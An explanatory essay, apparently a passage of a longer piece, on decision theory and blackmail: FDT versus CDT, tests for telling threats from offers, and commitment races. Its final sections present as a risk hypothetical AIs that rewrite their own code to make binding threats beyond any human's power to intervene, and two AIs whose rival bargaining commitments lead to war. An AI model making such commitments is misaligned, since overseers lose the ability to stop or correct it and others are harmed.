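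Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better over a lifetime, since an engineer would be foolish to build one for a world where somebody punishes FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because they count only problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on how it decides. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) adds that for every imagined punisher of FDT agents there is a mirror-image punisher of CDT agents, so the two cancel out unless one is more likely than the other. The fairness condition is a reasonable defence in the blackmail case, since Stormy cares only whether Donald will pay. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. If a game punishes anyone who acts like a particular FDT agent's copy, its outcome depends only on acts, but it still seems rigged against that agent.

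Another of Schwarz's examples involves no punisher. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and happy.

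### MacAskill: certain loss

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. A blackmail target that refuses when it knows exposure will follow violates this principle.

In MacAskill's example, which has no blackmailer, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is the last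 person in the universe. An agent that follows FDT takes the left box and burns to death.

A policy of taking the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs 100 dollars. The left box is better unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, defended this verdict in a comment on MacAskill's post. He argued that specifying an error rate implies that things could have gone otherwise, and that we should judge an agent by how it does across everything that could have happened.

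MacAskill anticipated this criterion and thought it would make agents ignore evidence. In his example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found she preferred hummus would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski replied that the best policy under her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like, and he is clearly right. But he has no answer to the bomb case that would persuade someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs.

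Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't said what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. A real agent that sees a bomb must then be facing one of the predictor's rare errors, and its response to the bomb could not have influenced her prediction, so an updateless agent would take the right-hand box. Likewise, refusing blackmail deters only a blackmailer who predicts how the target would respond to an actual threat.

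*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recasts the bomb problem as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand 100 dollars. If the company refuses, it loses its data, but the extortionist has wasted a hack and faces some trouble with the police, so she attacks only if she predicts payment. A company with a policy of refusing escapes attack in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. In the remaining case, it loses data it could have saved for 100 dollars. The post summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct. The comparison makes the FDT agent's choice easier to understand, but only by giving the predictor something to lose, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and had no stated reason to place a bomb.

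MacAskill also objects that people can often predict a choice without modelling how the chooser reasons, which matters more for real blackmail. In his example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent treats such a prediction as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. By the same reasoning, it would pay a blackmailer who picks her targets by age and income, because refusing would not have changed whom she picked. MacAskill thinks most predictions are like this. He also sees no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction that depends on the agent's decision procedure, and he thinks there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one may be computing something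 different or only using different notation.

*Pragmatic FDT* avoids the question of what makes two algorithms the same. Its agent looks for a match between its own decisions and someone else's predictions, using ordinary tests such as checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. It weights the benefit of acting on the match by the probability that the match is real, and if it finds nothing useful it acts as a CDT agent would. For the target of blackmail, the chance that there is no real match works much like *r*, the chance that the blackmailer will threaten regardless. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that people constantly reveal what rules they follow, sometimes by publishing essays on decision theory. This may be enough for a blackmailer to tell a stubborn person from a timid one, but it would rarely give her the accuracy she needs when the demand is tiny and exposure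 is ruinous.

### Reputation, commitment and pride

Causal decision theorists can often recommend refusal too, and the simplest reason is reputation. Suppose that refusing now would prevent all later demands, while paying would bring *n* more, each with a loss of 2. An agent that refuses loses 10 and one that pays loses 2 + 2*n*, so a CDT agent refuses if it expects more than four further demands. This reason doesn't apply in Schwarz's case, where the demand will never be repeated.

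A CDT agent can also bind itself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction. When she is right 99 per cent of the time, the commitment saves 1.88 on average, so the agent would pay up to that much for it. But the agent needs both the foresight to do this and a way to make the commitment hold. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, points out that adopting a policy isn't enough, because once the threat arrives the agent does better by dropping it, and the blackmailer can foresee this.

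Pruss imagines an agent that can lower its own utility for any outcome but never raise it. It might build a robot that gives it a painful shock if it pays a blackmailer. Suppose the agent would lose 2 units of utility by paying and 10 by being exposed. A shock worth 9 makes paying a loss of 11, so the agent would rather be exposed. It can't remove the shock afterwards. It could make itself pay by also lowering the utility of being exposed, say to a loss of 12, but it would then lose 11 by paying when it could have lost 10 by refusing. The penalty therefore stays effective, and a competent blackmailer leaves the agent alone. Pruss uses this as a model of promising, in which breaking a promise makes an outcome worse and keeping it adds nothing. If keeping a promise earned a bonus, people would have reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast.

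Schwarz prefers to change what the agent cares about. If Donald is proud enough to value bringing Stormy down at more than the 8 he would save by paying, refusing is his best act even under CDT. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others, and he suggests that evolution may have done something similar with people. But pride is cruder than an updateless policy, because a proud man also refuses a blackmailer who would have threatened him regardless, even when such blackmailers are common enough that refusing is a bad policy.

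MacAskill would apply CDT to characters and dispositions as well as to acts. Being the sort of person who refuses blackmail can then be right because of its effects, although paying is still the right act when a threat arrives. This is close to Parfit's position on useful but irrational dispositions. It explains why someone would want to become a refuser, but it gives a person who has been threatened two conflicting verdicts.

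### Commitment instead of choice

MacAskill complains that FDT and CDT aren't really rivals, because CDT assesses acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which decision procedure an agent should have. Some people sympathetic to FDT agree and propose treating it as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone accepts that a target should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. An agent could make one general commitment now to always do what it would have been good to have committed itself to. FDT would then be an attempt to work out what that commitment covers. Its supporters could go on refusing blackmail without claiming that refusing is the rational act once the letter has arrived.

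People may not be able to commit themselves in this way. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* observed that someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. People do sometimes act on a resolution just because they made it. Whether they would still do so if refusing blackmail meant ruin is a question of psychology rather than decision theory.

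A CDT agent that would rewrite itself before being copied or predicted sees no reason to do so afterwards. Suppose a blackmailer studies an agent on Monday and predicts how it will respond, and on Tuesday the agent makes its general commitment to refuse blackmail. The commitment can't affect Monday's prediction, so a CDT agent would exempt this blackmailer and pay her, while an FDT agent would refuse. Causal reasoning can therefore justify most of the general commitment but not all of it. This exception may matter little in practice, because few blackmailers could have predicted on Monday exactly which commitments someone would make on Tuesday.

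### Who responds to whom

Refusing works as a policy because the blackmailer adjusts to it. But she also has a policy, and her position mirrors the target's, as Ann's did Ben's. A target that can predict she will threaten regardless does best to pay, while a blackmailer who can predict that the target will refuse regardless does best not to threaten. Both outcomes are stable, since neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. Yudkowsky and Soares get the outcome that favours the target because they stipulate that the blackmailer first predicts the target's policy and then acts on her prediction, while the target's policy does not depend on hers.

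## Telling a threat from an offer, a warning or a natural hazard

An agent that refused every conditional demand could never buy anything, because a shopkeeper also hands over the goods only if the customer pays. A policy of refusing threats but accepting trades therefore needs a test to tell them apart. Decision theorists often call the threats they want to refuse "blackmail", meaning extortion of any kind. In law the word usually covers only threats to reveal a secret, and even that narrower idea is puzzling. Westen's *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) starts from the fact that most people want to punish someone who charges a celebrity for silence, although people may lawfully sell information.

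The earlier definition of a threat mentions harm to the target and a cost to the threatener. Both mean that someone ends up worse off, but the definition leaves open what to compare with. Five cases show how much depends on this:

- **A blackmail letter.** As before, the target loses 2 by paying and 10 if the secret comes out. The blackmailer gains 2 from a payment and loses 1 by publishing.
- **A lender** who will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying.
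- **A seller** who will walk away from any offer below £500 for a trinket worth £9 to him and £1,000 to the buyer.
- **A boulder** rolling towards a car whose driver can swerve.
- **An altered driver**, who has changed his own mind so that he always drives straight on, because he expects others to get out of his way.

Most people would pay the lender, haggle with the seller and swerve for the boulder, and the case for refusal applies to the letter. But Armstrong (2013) pointed out in *Duller blackmail definitions* that the letter and a stubborn seller have the same formal structure. In both cases, someone commits that, unless the other person pays, he will do something he would rather not do, and the other person wishes he hadn't made the commitment.

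### Harm compared with a default

Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* discusses the most natural test, which compares the target's options with what people think happens by default, when nobody does anything in particular. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options that are both worse than this default, while a trader offers something better than it.

Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* turns the idea into a list of conditions. The extorter does best if the victim gives in, but the victim would prefer the default. Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down or never having made it. It is also worse for the victim than the default, which is what makes the threat extortion. The letter meets every condition, but the seller's offer fails the last one, because if he walks away the buyer is back where she started.

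With the lender, the answer depends on which default one picks. Repossession leaves the borrower worse off than if he stayed in the house, but no worse off than the contract he signed provides for. Armstrong thinks disagreements about the default explain why extortion is so hard to identify in practice. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey.

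He also imagines a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and offers to sell them back. This looks like pure blackmail. If the couple happened to be in the background of another picture, though, the photographer could say he was charging a fee for suppressing it. Perhaps he chooses to work in places where such couples meet. Or perhaps photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living, leaving only those who work in such places, though none of them planned it.

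Nesov's doubts go further. Once the letter has arrived, the default is no longer available, and the target has to choose between −2 and −10. A utility scale has no natural zero, so adding 10 to every outcome leaves the decision unchanged. The options are then 8 and 0, which could also describe a buyer considering a purchase. If the starting point is low enough, any restraint looks like a favour, such as "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car". Nesov suggested that "blackmail" is a feeling that one shouldn't cooperate, for reasons one can't inspect. If he is right, "do not respond to blackmail" is nearly empty advice, because the difficult part is deciding what to call blackmail, and people have already done that by intuition.

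Oscar Cunningham, replying to Armstrong, tried to explain the difference by how people divide a surplus. If the buyer gets the trinket and pays £9 to cover the seller's loss, £991 remains to be split, and no split is obviously right. Destroying the letters saves the blackmailer 1 and the target 10, a surplus of 11. Here the obvious split is for the blackmailer to destroy the letters and ask for nothing, so that each keeps what they have saved. On this account, her demand is offensive because she wants more than that. This describes the intuition well, but the split is obvious only to someone who already takes "no letters published, no money paid" as the default.

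Another commenter in the same discussion insisted that the default is an objective fact, the state of things before the negotiation. Nesov asked him to suppose a landslide was already heading for someone's house before the negotiation began. Things were then getting worse for reasons unrelated to the negotiation, so the default has to be a forecast. But if the forecast includes the landslide, it is unclear why it should leave out an opponent who was already bound to make a threat.

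Philosophers have had the same difficulty. In his 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick held that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would be in the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a set of course notes, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to compare the consequences with what would happen without the proposer's own contribution.

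Nozick also saw that what normally happens can differ from what ought to happen. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal day but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so the proposal counts as a threat because the slave would prefer not to be beaten.

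According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thought different baselines could be useful depending on what is at issue. Here, a policy of refusal is meant to reduce the number of demands. If the owner would have kept beating the slave daily anyway, the slave gains nothing by refusing the task, although the owner wrongs the slave either way. So the moral baseline is suitable for blaming the owner, but not for deciding whether to refuse.

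### Purpose and cost

Since Nozick, most philosophers have looked at how a demand changes the recipient's situation, as Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes. The alternative is to look at the person making the demand.

One such test is whether that person is deliberately trying to minimise someone else's utility, doing something only because the other person minds. Someone who builds a road through a house because it is the shortest route is not threatening the owner, but he is if he would have gone around a house whose owner didn't care. The blackmailer publishes only because the target would hate it, whereas the lender would seize the house even if the borrower were glad to leave. The boulder has no purpose. The test also wrongly clears the altered driver, because he now drives straight on whether anyone minds or not. And a responder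 in the Ultimatum game who rejects 1 dollar out of 10 does so to deprive the proposer of 9, so she would count as the one making threats.

A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposed another test, arguing that a "threat" isn't really one if carrying it out leaves the speaker no worse off than never having made it. The commenter was worried about people who ignore their mortgage lender and lose their homes. If a borrower defaults and the house would sell for 150,000 dollars, the lender gains by repossessing it. If he writes to say he will do so, that is a warning, since he is only telling the borrower what he will do anyway in his own interest.

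But suppose the house is in such poor condition that seizing it would cost the lender more than he could sell it for, and he would seize it only to keep his other borrowers paying. The same letter is then a threat by the cost test, although the borrower still shouldn't expect to keep the house by refusing to pay.

The cost test does better when the default is unclear. In an example from *Semi open thread blackmail*, someone agrees to make a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1, green paint costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The maker then says he will paint the car green unless the buyer pays more. They could argue about whether the default was a black car or a car of any colour, but the cost test doesn't require an answer. Green paint would cost the maker £149 more than black, and he would use it only to get the buyer to pay, so this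 is a threat.

People who enjoy doing harm are a problem for this test. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes Alice, who can press a button that destroys Bob's 10,000 dollars at a cost of 500 dollars to herself, and who demands 1,000 dollars not to. This is plainly a threat. But if the enjoyment of ruining him were worth 600 dollars to her, she would gain overall by pressing the button, and by the cost test she would no longer be threatening him. Most people would still call it extortion, but the test's result is defensible as guidance for Bob. Alice would press the button even if she knew he would never pay, so refusing would not protect his money, and he should pay if that will really stop her.

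### What the other side would have done

Samin accepted the point about mortgages, reasoning that someone who acts in their own interest, and not to make another person do something, isn't threatening anybody. On this view, a tenant should pay the rent because the landlord would otherwise evict him to let the flat to someone else. This test gives sensible answers for the letter, the lender and the boulder. It also identifies the altered driver as making a threat, provided one asks why he altered himself. But it gives the wrong answer for the seller, who turns down £400 for a £9 trinket purely to make the buyer offer £500.

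Cunningham proposed calling a commitment blackmail if it makes the other person wish she had committed earlier to refusing. Armstrong replied that every example he had come up with fits this definition, and the seller's commitment fits it too, since the buyer would like to have committed to paying no more than £10.

A better test, suggested in the replies to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, takes the default to be what the other side would have done if he had thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. The blackmailer wouldn't have sent the letter, and the target would have been better off. The altered driver would have left his mind alone. The seller would have kept his trinket or sold it to somebody else, so the buyer would have missed a bargain. The lender wouldn't have made the loan, and the boulder would have rolled down the hill anyway. By this test, only the letter and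 the altered driver are threats. Whether £500 is a fair price for the trinket is a separate dispute about how to share a gain.

This is the most promising of the tests, because it compares the same things that an updateless agent compares when it chooses a policy. But it is imprecise. Another commenter objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" could be almost anything, including a random number generator. The test also depends on facts about the other side that are hard to check. A stranger who demands 1,000 dollars to pull a drowning child out of a pond is extorting money if he would otherwise have rescued the child for nothing, and selling a service if he would otherwise have walked past. He therefore has a reason to pretend that he would have walked past. Armstrong describes negotiators who similarly pass off a threat as a warning by saying that they personally are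 happy with a deal but may be unable to control their army.

Criminal law is an awkward case for all of these tests. Prison is costly for the state and harmful to the prisoner, and it is meant partly to influence what people do. One commenter on Nesov's post complained that his rule had become "don't submit to blackmail" with an ugly list of exempt organisations. Samin thinks punishment that exists only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A reader replied that the state has reason to punish a defiant individual anyway, to discourage everyone else. That reply settles what one person should do. A penalty may well be a threat, but if the state will impose it whatever that person's policy is, refusing to be deterred only gets him imprisoned.

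### Boulders, delegates and altered minds

Samin advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, and refusing outright when the other side's payoffs are unknown. A reader objected that a driver doesn't know a boulder's payoffs either, but should still swerve. However, if everyone swerves for boulders, agents have an incentive to look like boulders. Samin replied that by "stone" he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He said an agent should swerve for natural boulders, but not for those somebody created to influence its response.

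At the moment of decision, a boulder from a landslide and a driver who has committed to not swerving may present an agent with the same choice. Swerving is slightly bad and a collision is much worse, so an updateful agent swerves in both cases. An updateless agent also considers the worlds in which nobody has made the commitment yet. Its policy has no effect on landslides, but it may affect whether someone decides to make such a commitment, so it matters to the agent how a fixed behaviour came about.

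Delegation raises the same issue even when nobody's mind is rewritten. A company can have complaints answered by a clerk who has no authority to give refunds, so that arguing with the clerk is pointless. Schelling noted that extortionists employ thugs and sadists, who will reliably carry out threats their employer might shrink from. The clerk or the thug may be as unresponsive as a rock, but whoever chose them considered how people would respond. One reply to Samin therefore treats whoever sent them as the real player. The same applies to an Alice who trained herself to enjoy ruining people so that her threats would pass the cost test.

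Often the agent can't tell what it is facing. Suppose a natural boulder appears with probability *q* whatever the driver's policy is. A manufactured one appears with a further probability *m* if she is known to swerve, but nobody makes one if she is known to stand firm. She loses 2 by swerving and 10 in a collision. These are the stakes of the blackmail letter, so again she should stand firm only if natural boulders make up less than a fifth of those that a swerving driver would meet. In general, the threshold is the loss from swerving divided by the loss from a collision. With real boulders that ratio is tiny, so a driver should swerve even if she suspects that an extortionist made most of them.

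The probability *q* has to include every boulder that would have come anyway, even those made by people. Samin goes further, saying an agent shouldn't swerve for someone who became a boulder because he expected agents in general to swerve. The UDT formula supports this only if the agent's own policy affects that expectation or is logically correlated with the behaviour that led to it. If the altered driver formed his expectation by watching a thousand timid motorists, one more motorist who refuses to swerve will be hit without deterring anyone.

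A driver can lose much less if she is known to be able to tell natural boulders from manufactured ones. If *q* is 5 per cent and *m* is 30 per cent, she loses only 0.1 on average, compared with 0.7 if she always swerves and 0.5 if she always stands firm. She can deter makers without recognising every manufactured boulder. Suppose a maker gains 2 if the driver swerves and loses 1 if she doesn't, and the driver recognises a manufactured boulder with probability *d*. The maker then expects 2(1 − *d*) − *d*, which is negative when *d* is above two thirds. But the driver has to avoid mistaking natural boulders for manufactured ones, because each time she does, she loses 10 instead of the 2 she would have lost by swerving.

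Targets can also turn themselves into rocks. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also launch a nuclear strike. One argument there is that a rational agent would rather be a rock that always defects than be able to give in when threatened with a strike for defecting. The reply is that the other player might have good reason to become someone who nukes such rocks, so agents would gain nothing by turning into one.

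## Why agents may race to commit first

When both sides of a threat can commit to a policy regardless of what the other does, the argument for refusing blackmail also supports making it. A blackmailer can resolve to make the threat whatever the target's policy is, because a target that foresees this will pay. Like a resolve never to pay, this policy ignores the other side's policy, and it works only if the other side isn't doing the same.

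Suppose that the target and the blackmailer in the case of the blackmail letter can each be firm or flexible. A firm target always refuses, and a flexible one pays only a blackmailer who would threaten it regardless. A firm blackmailer threatens regardless, and a flexible one threatens only those she expects to pay. The target's payoff comes first:

| | Flexible blackmailer | Firm blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
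| **Flexible target** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **Firm target** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |

Whichever column the blackmailer chooses, the target does no better by being firm. Firmness helps the target only by leading her to choose flexibility, which she prefers against a firm target, over firmness, which she prefers against a flexible one. If she became firm without considering the target, being firm would increase the target's loss from 2 to 10. Her own firmness has the same weakness, because she gains 2 against a flexible target but loses 1 against a firm one. Any general reason for the target to ignore her policy is therefore also a reason for her to ignore the target's.

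### The Countess, the Baron and the mayor

Armstrong described a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it came out. The Baron wants 10 from her. He can plan to reveal the affair only if she refuses, to reveal it only if she pays, to reveal it regardless, or to stay silent regardless. He works out how she would respond to each plan if she took it as fixed. She would pay only under the first plan, so he chooses it and collects 10. The 100 he would lose by revealing the affair doesn't deter him, and neither would adding a promise to burn down his own palace to the threat, because she pays and he never has to carry it out.

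All of this depends on the Countess taking the Baron's plan as given while he works out her response to it. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes. The Baron and the Countess can't both have it. If she also chooses by working out his response to each of her policies, each calculation depends on the other, and simple programs that carried them out would run forever.

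Readers asked what would stop the Countess from having committed never to pay. Nothing in the model does, since it shows only that a Countess who reasons in a certain way is open to blackmail, and one who reasons differently might not be. One commenter concluded that whoever commits first wins. Another objected that an agent's source code settles from the start what it will do, so it makes no sense to ask when it committed. The two commenters came close to agreeing that the outcome depends on which side learns about the other's commitment while it can still adapt.

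A later forum question presented the same problem as a story. A new mayor with dark secrets has himself hypnotised on a live stream so that he can never give in to blackmail. The hypnosis is unbreakable, so would-be blackmailers give up, and soon every new mayor does the same on the first day in office. Then, on election night, a candidate who is about to win receives a video of the local crime boss being hypnotised to blackmail the next mayor, even if the mayor has been hypnotised too. If the mayor gives in, the mayor loses 10 and the boss gains 20. If the mayor refuses, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, so the usual hypnosis would now only commit the mayor to losing 100.

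The person asking wanted to know whether the first to commit wins, and what happens if both sides can act as though they had committed earlier, as an updateless agent does. The mayor could act as if he had committed before the video, and the boss could act as if he had committed even earlier, with no obvious place to stop.

One reply treated the boss and the mayor as programs that each output 1 or 0, where 1 means "blackmail" for the boss and "give in" for the mayor. If the boss's program threatens only when this would make the mayor give in, and the mayor's program detects this and refuses, there is no blackmail. If both programs ignore each other, the boss threatens and the mayor refuses. If each runs the other before answering, neither finishes. The programs don't depend on what 1 and 0 stand for, so their logic alone can't favour refusing over threatening, though the payoffs attached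 to the outputs might still favour one side.

### Kokotajlo's commitment races

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and safety researcher, described the general difficulty as the commitment races problem. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo argued that "consequentialists" are prone to such races. By this he means agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care about history, including whether somebody maliciously arranged the options they now face.

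He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, however those incentives came about. Concern for reputation usually hides this behavior. For example, even a consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if he expects that giving in will lead to more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

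"First" here refers to order in the agents' reasoning rather than to clock time. Each agent learns about the others as it reasons, and its choice at any point depends on the commitments it has learned about by then. Suppose Alice commits on Tuesday and Bob on Friday. If Alice worked out on Monday that Bob would stand firm whatever she did, she will commit to yielding, and Bob wins even though he commits three days later. An agent can therefore lose the race by thinking about its opponent, which gives it a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

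Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, because from then on the agent acts on the prior it had at that moment. Kokotajlo thinks such an agent can still be a bully and a coward. Its best policy is to make demands of others if, under that prior, it expects them to give in, and to give in itself if it expects them to have already committed.

His main example involves two AIs that mean no harm. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

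The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard answers to how two bargainers should divide a gain. The Nash solution maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents divide 100 units. Agent A values every unit equally, but agent B has no use for more than 50. Under the Nash solution, each gets 50. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, so both get two thirds of their maximum. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they claim 116.7 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully. If each had adopted the other's standard, they would claim only 83.3 units, and their claims would not conflict.

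Agents that learned more before committing could have anticipated this clash. The group would be better off if everyone took the time to learn, but each agent gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that a commitment delegated to an AI may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives people a reason to delegate, but if no human can intervene, nobody can stop a mistaken or disproportionate commitment. People rarely make threats that would hurt them to carry out, but Kokotajlo doubts that this is much comfort, since an AI could commit itself just by changing its code. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly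 if she had been able to make that threat credible.

### When is it worth committing blind?

The earlier Chicken payoffs (5 for winning, −1 for yielding to a firm driver and −100 for a crash) illustrate how strong the temptation is. Suppose a driver can either commit to standing firm now, without knowing what the other has done, or wait and find out. If she waits and learns that the other has committed, she yields. If the other has not committed, they toss a fair coin to decide who yields, which is worth an average of 2 to each. If she commits and the other has not, the other yields.

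Let *c* be the probability she assigns to the other being committed. Her expected payoffs are

$$\text{commit: } 5(1-c) - 100c = 5 - 105c, \qquad \text{wait: } 2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c.$$

Committing is better when 102*c* is less than 3, which means when *c* is below 1/34, or about 3 per cent.

| Chance that the other is committed | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.95 | 1.97 |
| 2% | 2.90 | 1.94 |
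| 3% | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10% | −5.50 | 1.70 |

Two drivers who both estimate *c* at 2 per cent will both commit and crash, losing 100 each. Had they both waited, each would have had an expected gain of 2. Both drivers calculated correctly but badly misjudged each other.

Accurate beliefs would make crashes rare. In a large population where one driver in 34 commits early, committing and waiting are equally good, and two committed drivers meet only about once in 1,156 encounters. But drivers who meet once, with no record of similar encounters, have nothing to keep their estimates accurate. A worse crash would only partly deter them from committing. If each driver lost 1,000 in a crash, committing would be better only when *c* was below 0.3 per cent, but each driver also knows that the other has more to fear and may therefore lower her estimate of *c*.

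Logical correlation could be a better safeguard. Suppose that if one driver waits, the other is sure to wait, and if the first commits, the other commits with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth 2 to the first driver and committing is worth 5 − 105*p*, so committing is better only when *p* is below 1/35. Even a slight tendency to reason alike would therefore keep both drivers from committing.

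Dai drew attention to a remark in a 2009 discussion that an agent can't always gain by thinking less than its opponents, because its decision to think less may be correlated with theirs. He saw this as a possible way out of the race, but disliked the prospect of having to use such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before committing.

### Refusing to look

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so one commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in a game of chicken could put on a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter also imagined adding a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves, so that a blindfolded driver could still avoid a crash.

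Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is also a commitment. The blindfolded driver has committed to acting on her prior, hoping that the other driver will see the blindfold and adapt. Whether adding the scanner is wise depends on what she expects the other driver to do, so although blindfolds remove the advantage of a visible commitment, the drivers could still misjudge each other and crash.

Updateless agents may end up in much the same position. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni grants that updateless reasoning can prevent careless commitments. An agent that failed to consider another fair way of dividing the gains can do what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. But each of two updateless agents may still avoid letting its demand depend on the other's, because that would weaken its bargaining position.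 They are then back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each stands firm if it believes, based on its prior, that the other will probably yield, and the two may have different priors.

Another suggestion was to make commitments conditional, with clauses such as "unless I meet an agent that has committed to X". Kokotajlo thought this was useful but not a solution. The agent still has to work out which exceptions to allow, which may take a long time. While it is thinking, it may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten it regardless. If it then adds an exception for that kind of agent, it has given in.

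### Would sensible agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems to have committed. If somebody demands 6 of the 10 dollars in an Ultimatum game, he would refuse just often enough that their expected payoff is at most the 5 dollars he considers fair. Committing earlier would not help them. He would not escalate the conflict over the extra dollar or look for ways to hurt them in return. His earlier suspicion that two perfectly rational agents must have some alternative to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma led him to develop his own decision theory. He recommends the same suspicion towards the idea that whoever moves first in an Ultimatum game gets 9 dollars.

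Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. An agent that responds in Yudkowsky's way isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and he expects that agents worthy of being called rational would handle these cases well. But he worries about the AIs that people will actually build. Experts asked for an account of rationality today would probably offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, and an agent that follows any of these responds to a commitment as a coward would. An AI might also get caught in a race before it can adopt anything better.

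Dai was less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, and Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai thought it possible that everyone would just try to win the race as cleverly as they could, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky answered that he too saw a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He had been describing what a solution would have to look like.

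The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to rely on each other. In Chicken and the Ultimatum game, as DiGiovanni points out, the players may disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for. Being better at coordinating doesn't settle that disagreement.

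DiGiovanni also argues that making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same policy or if the other side adapts to it. The fair agent has chosen not to adapt to others' demands, so it can't be very confident that they will adapt to its own. An exploiter may reason that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand, and that compromising would only give up bargaining power. If it then harms itself to punish a fair agent, it is carrying out a policy that looked beneficial beforehand.

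DiGiovanni also does not expect capable agents to converge on one way of bargaining. Agents that share a decision theory may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods. And an agent may enter a high-stakes negotiation long before it can reason as well as it ever will.

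A commenter told Yudkowsky that the other player could check what he considers fair and punish him according to how far it is from her own idea of fairness. This would give him an incentive to adopt her standard, just as his refusals are meant to give her an incentive to adopt his. Yudkowsky replied that smart agents would not play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets 9 dollars, and that he would refuse any offer below 9 from someone who did. He said that would be bad luck for them, and the commenter pointed out that it would be bad luck for him too, since he would lose the dollar. Wanting a policy that doesn't reward attempts to outsmart it is also a view about fairness, and other agents might not share it.

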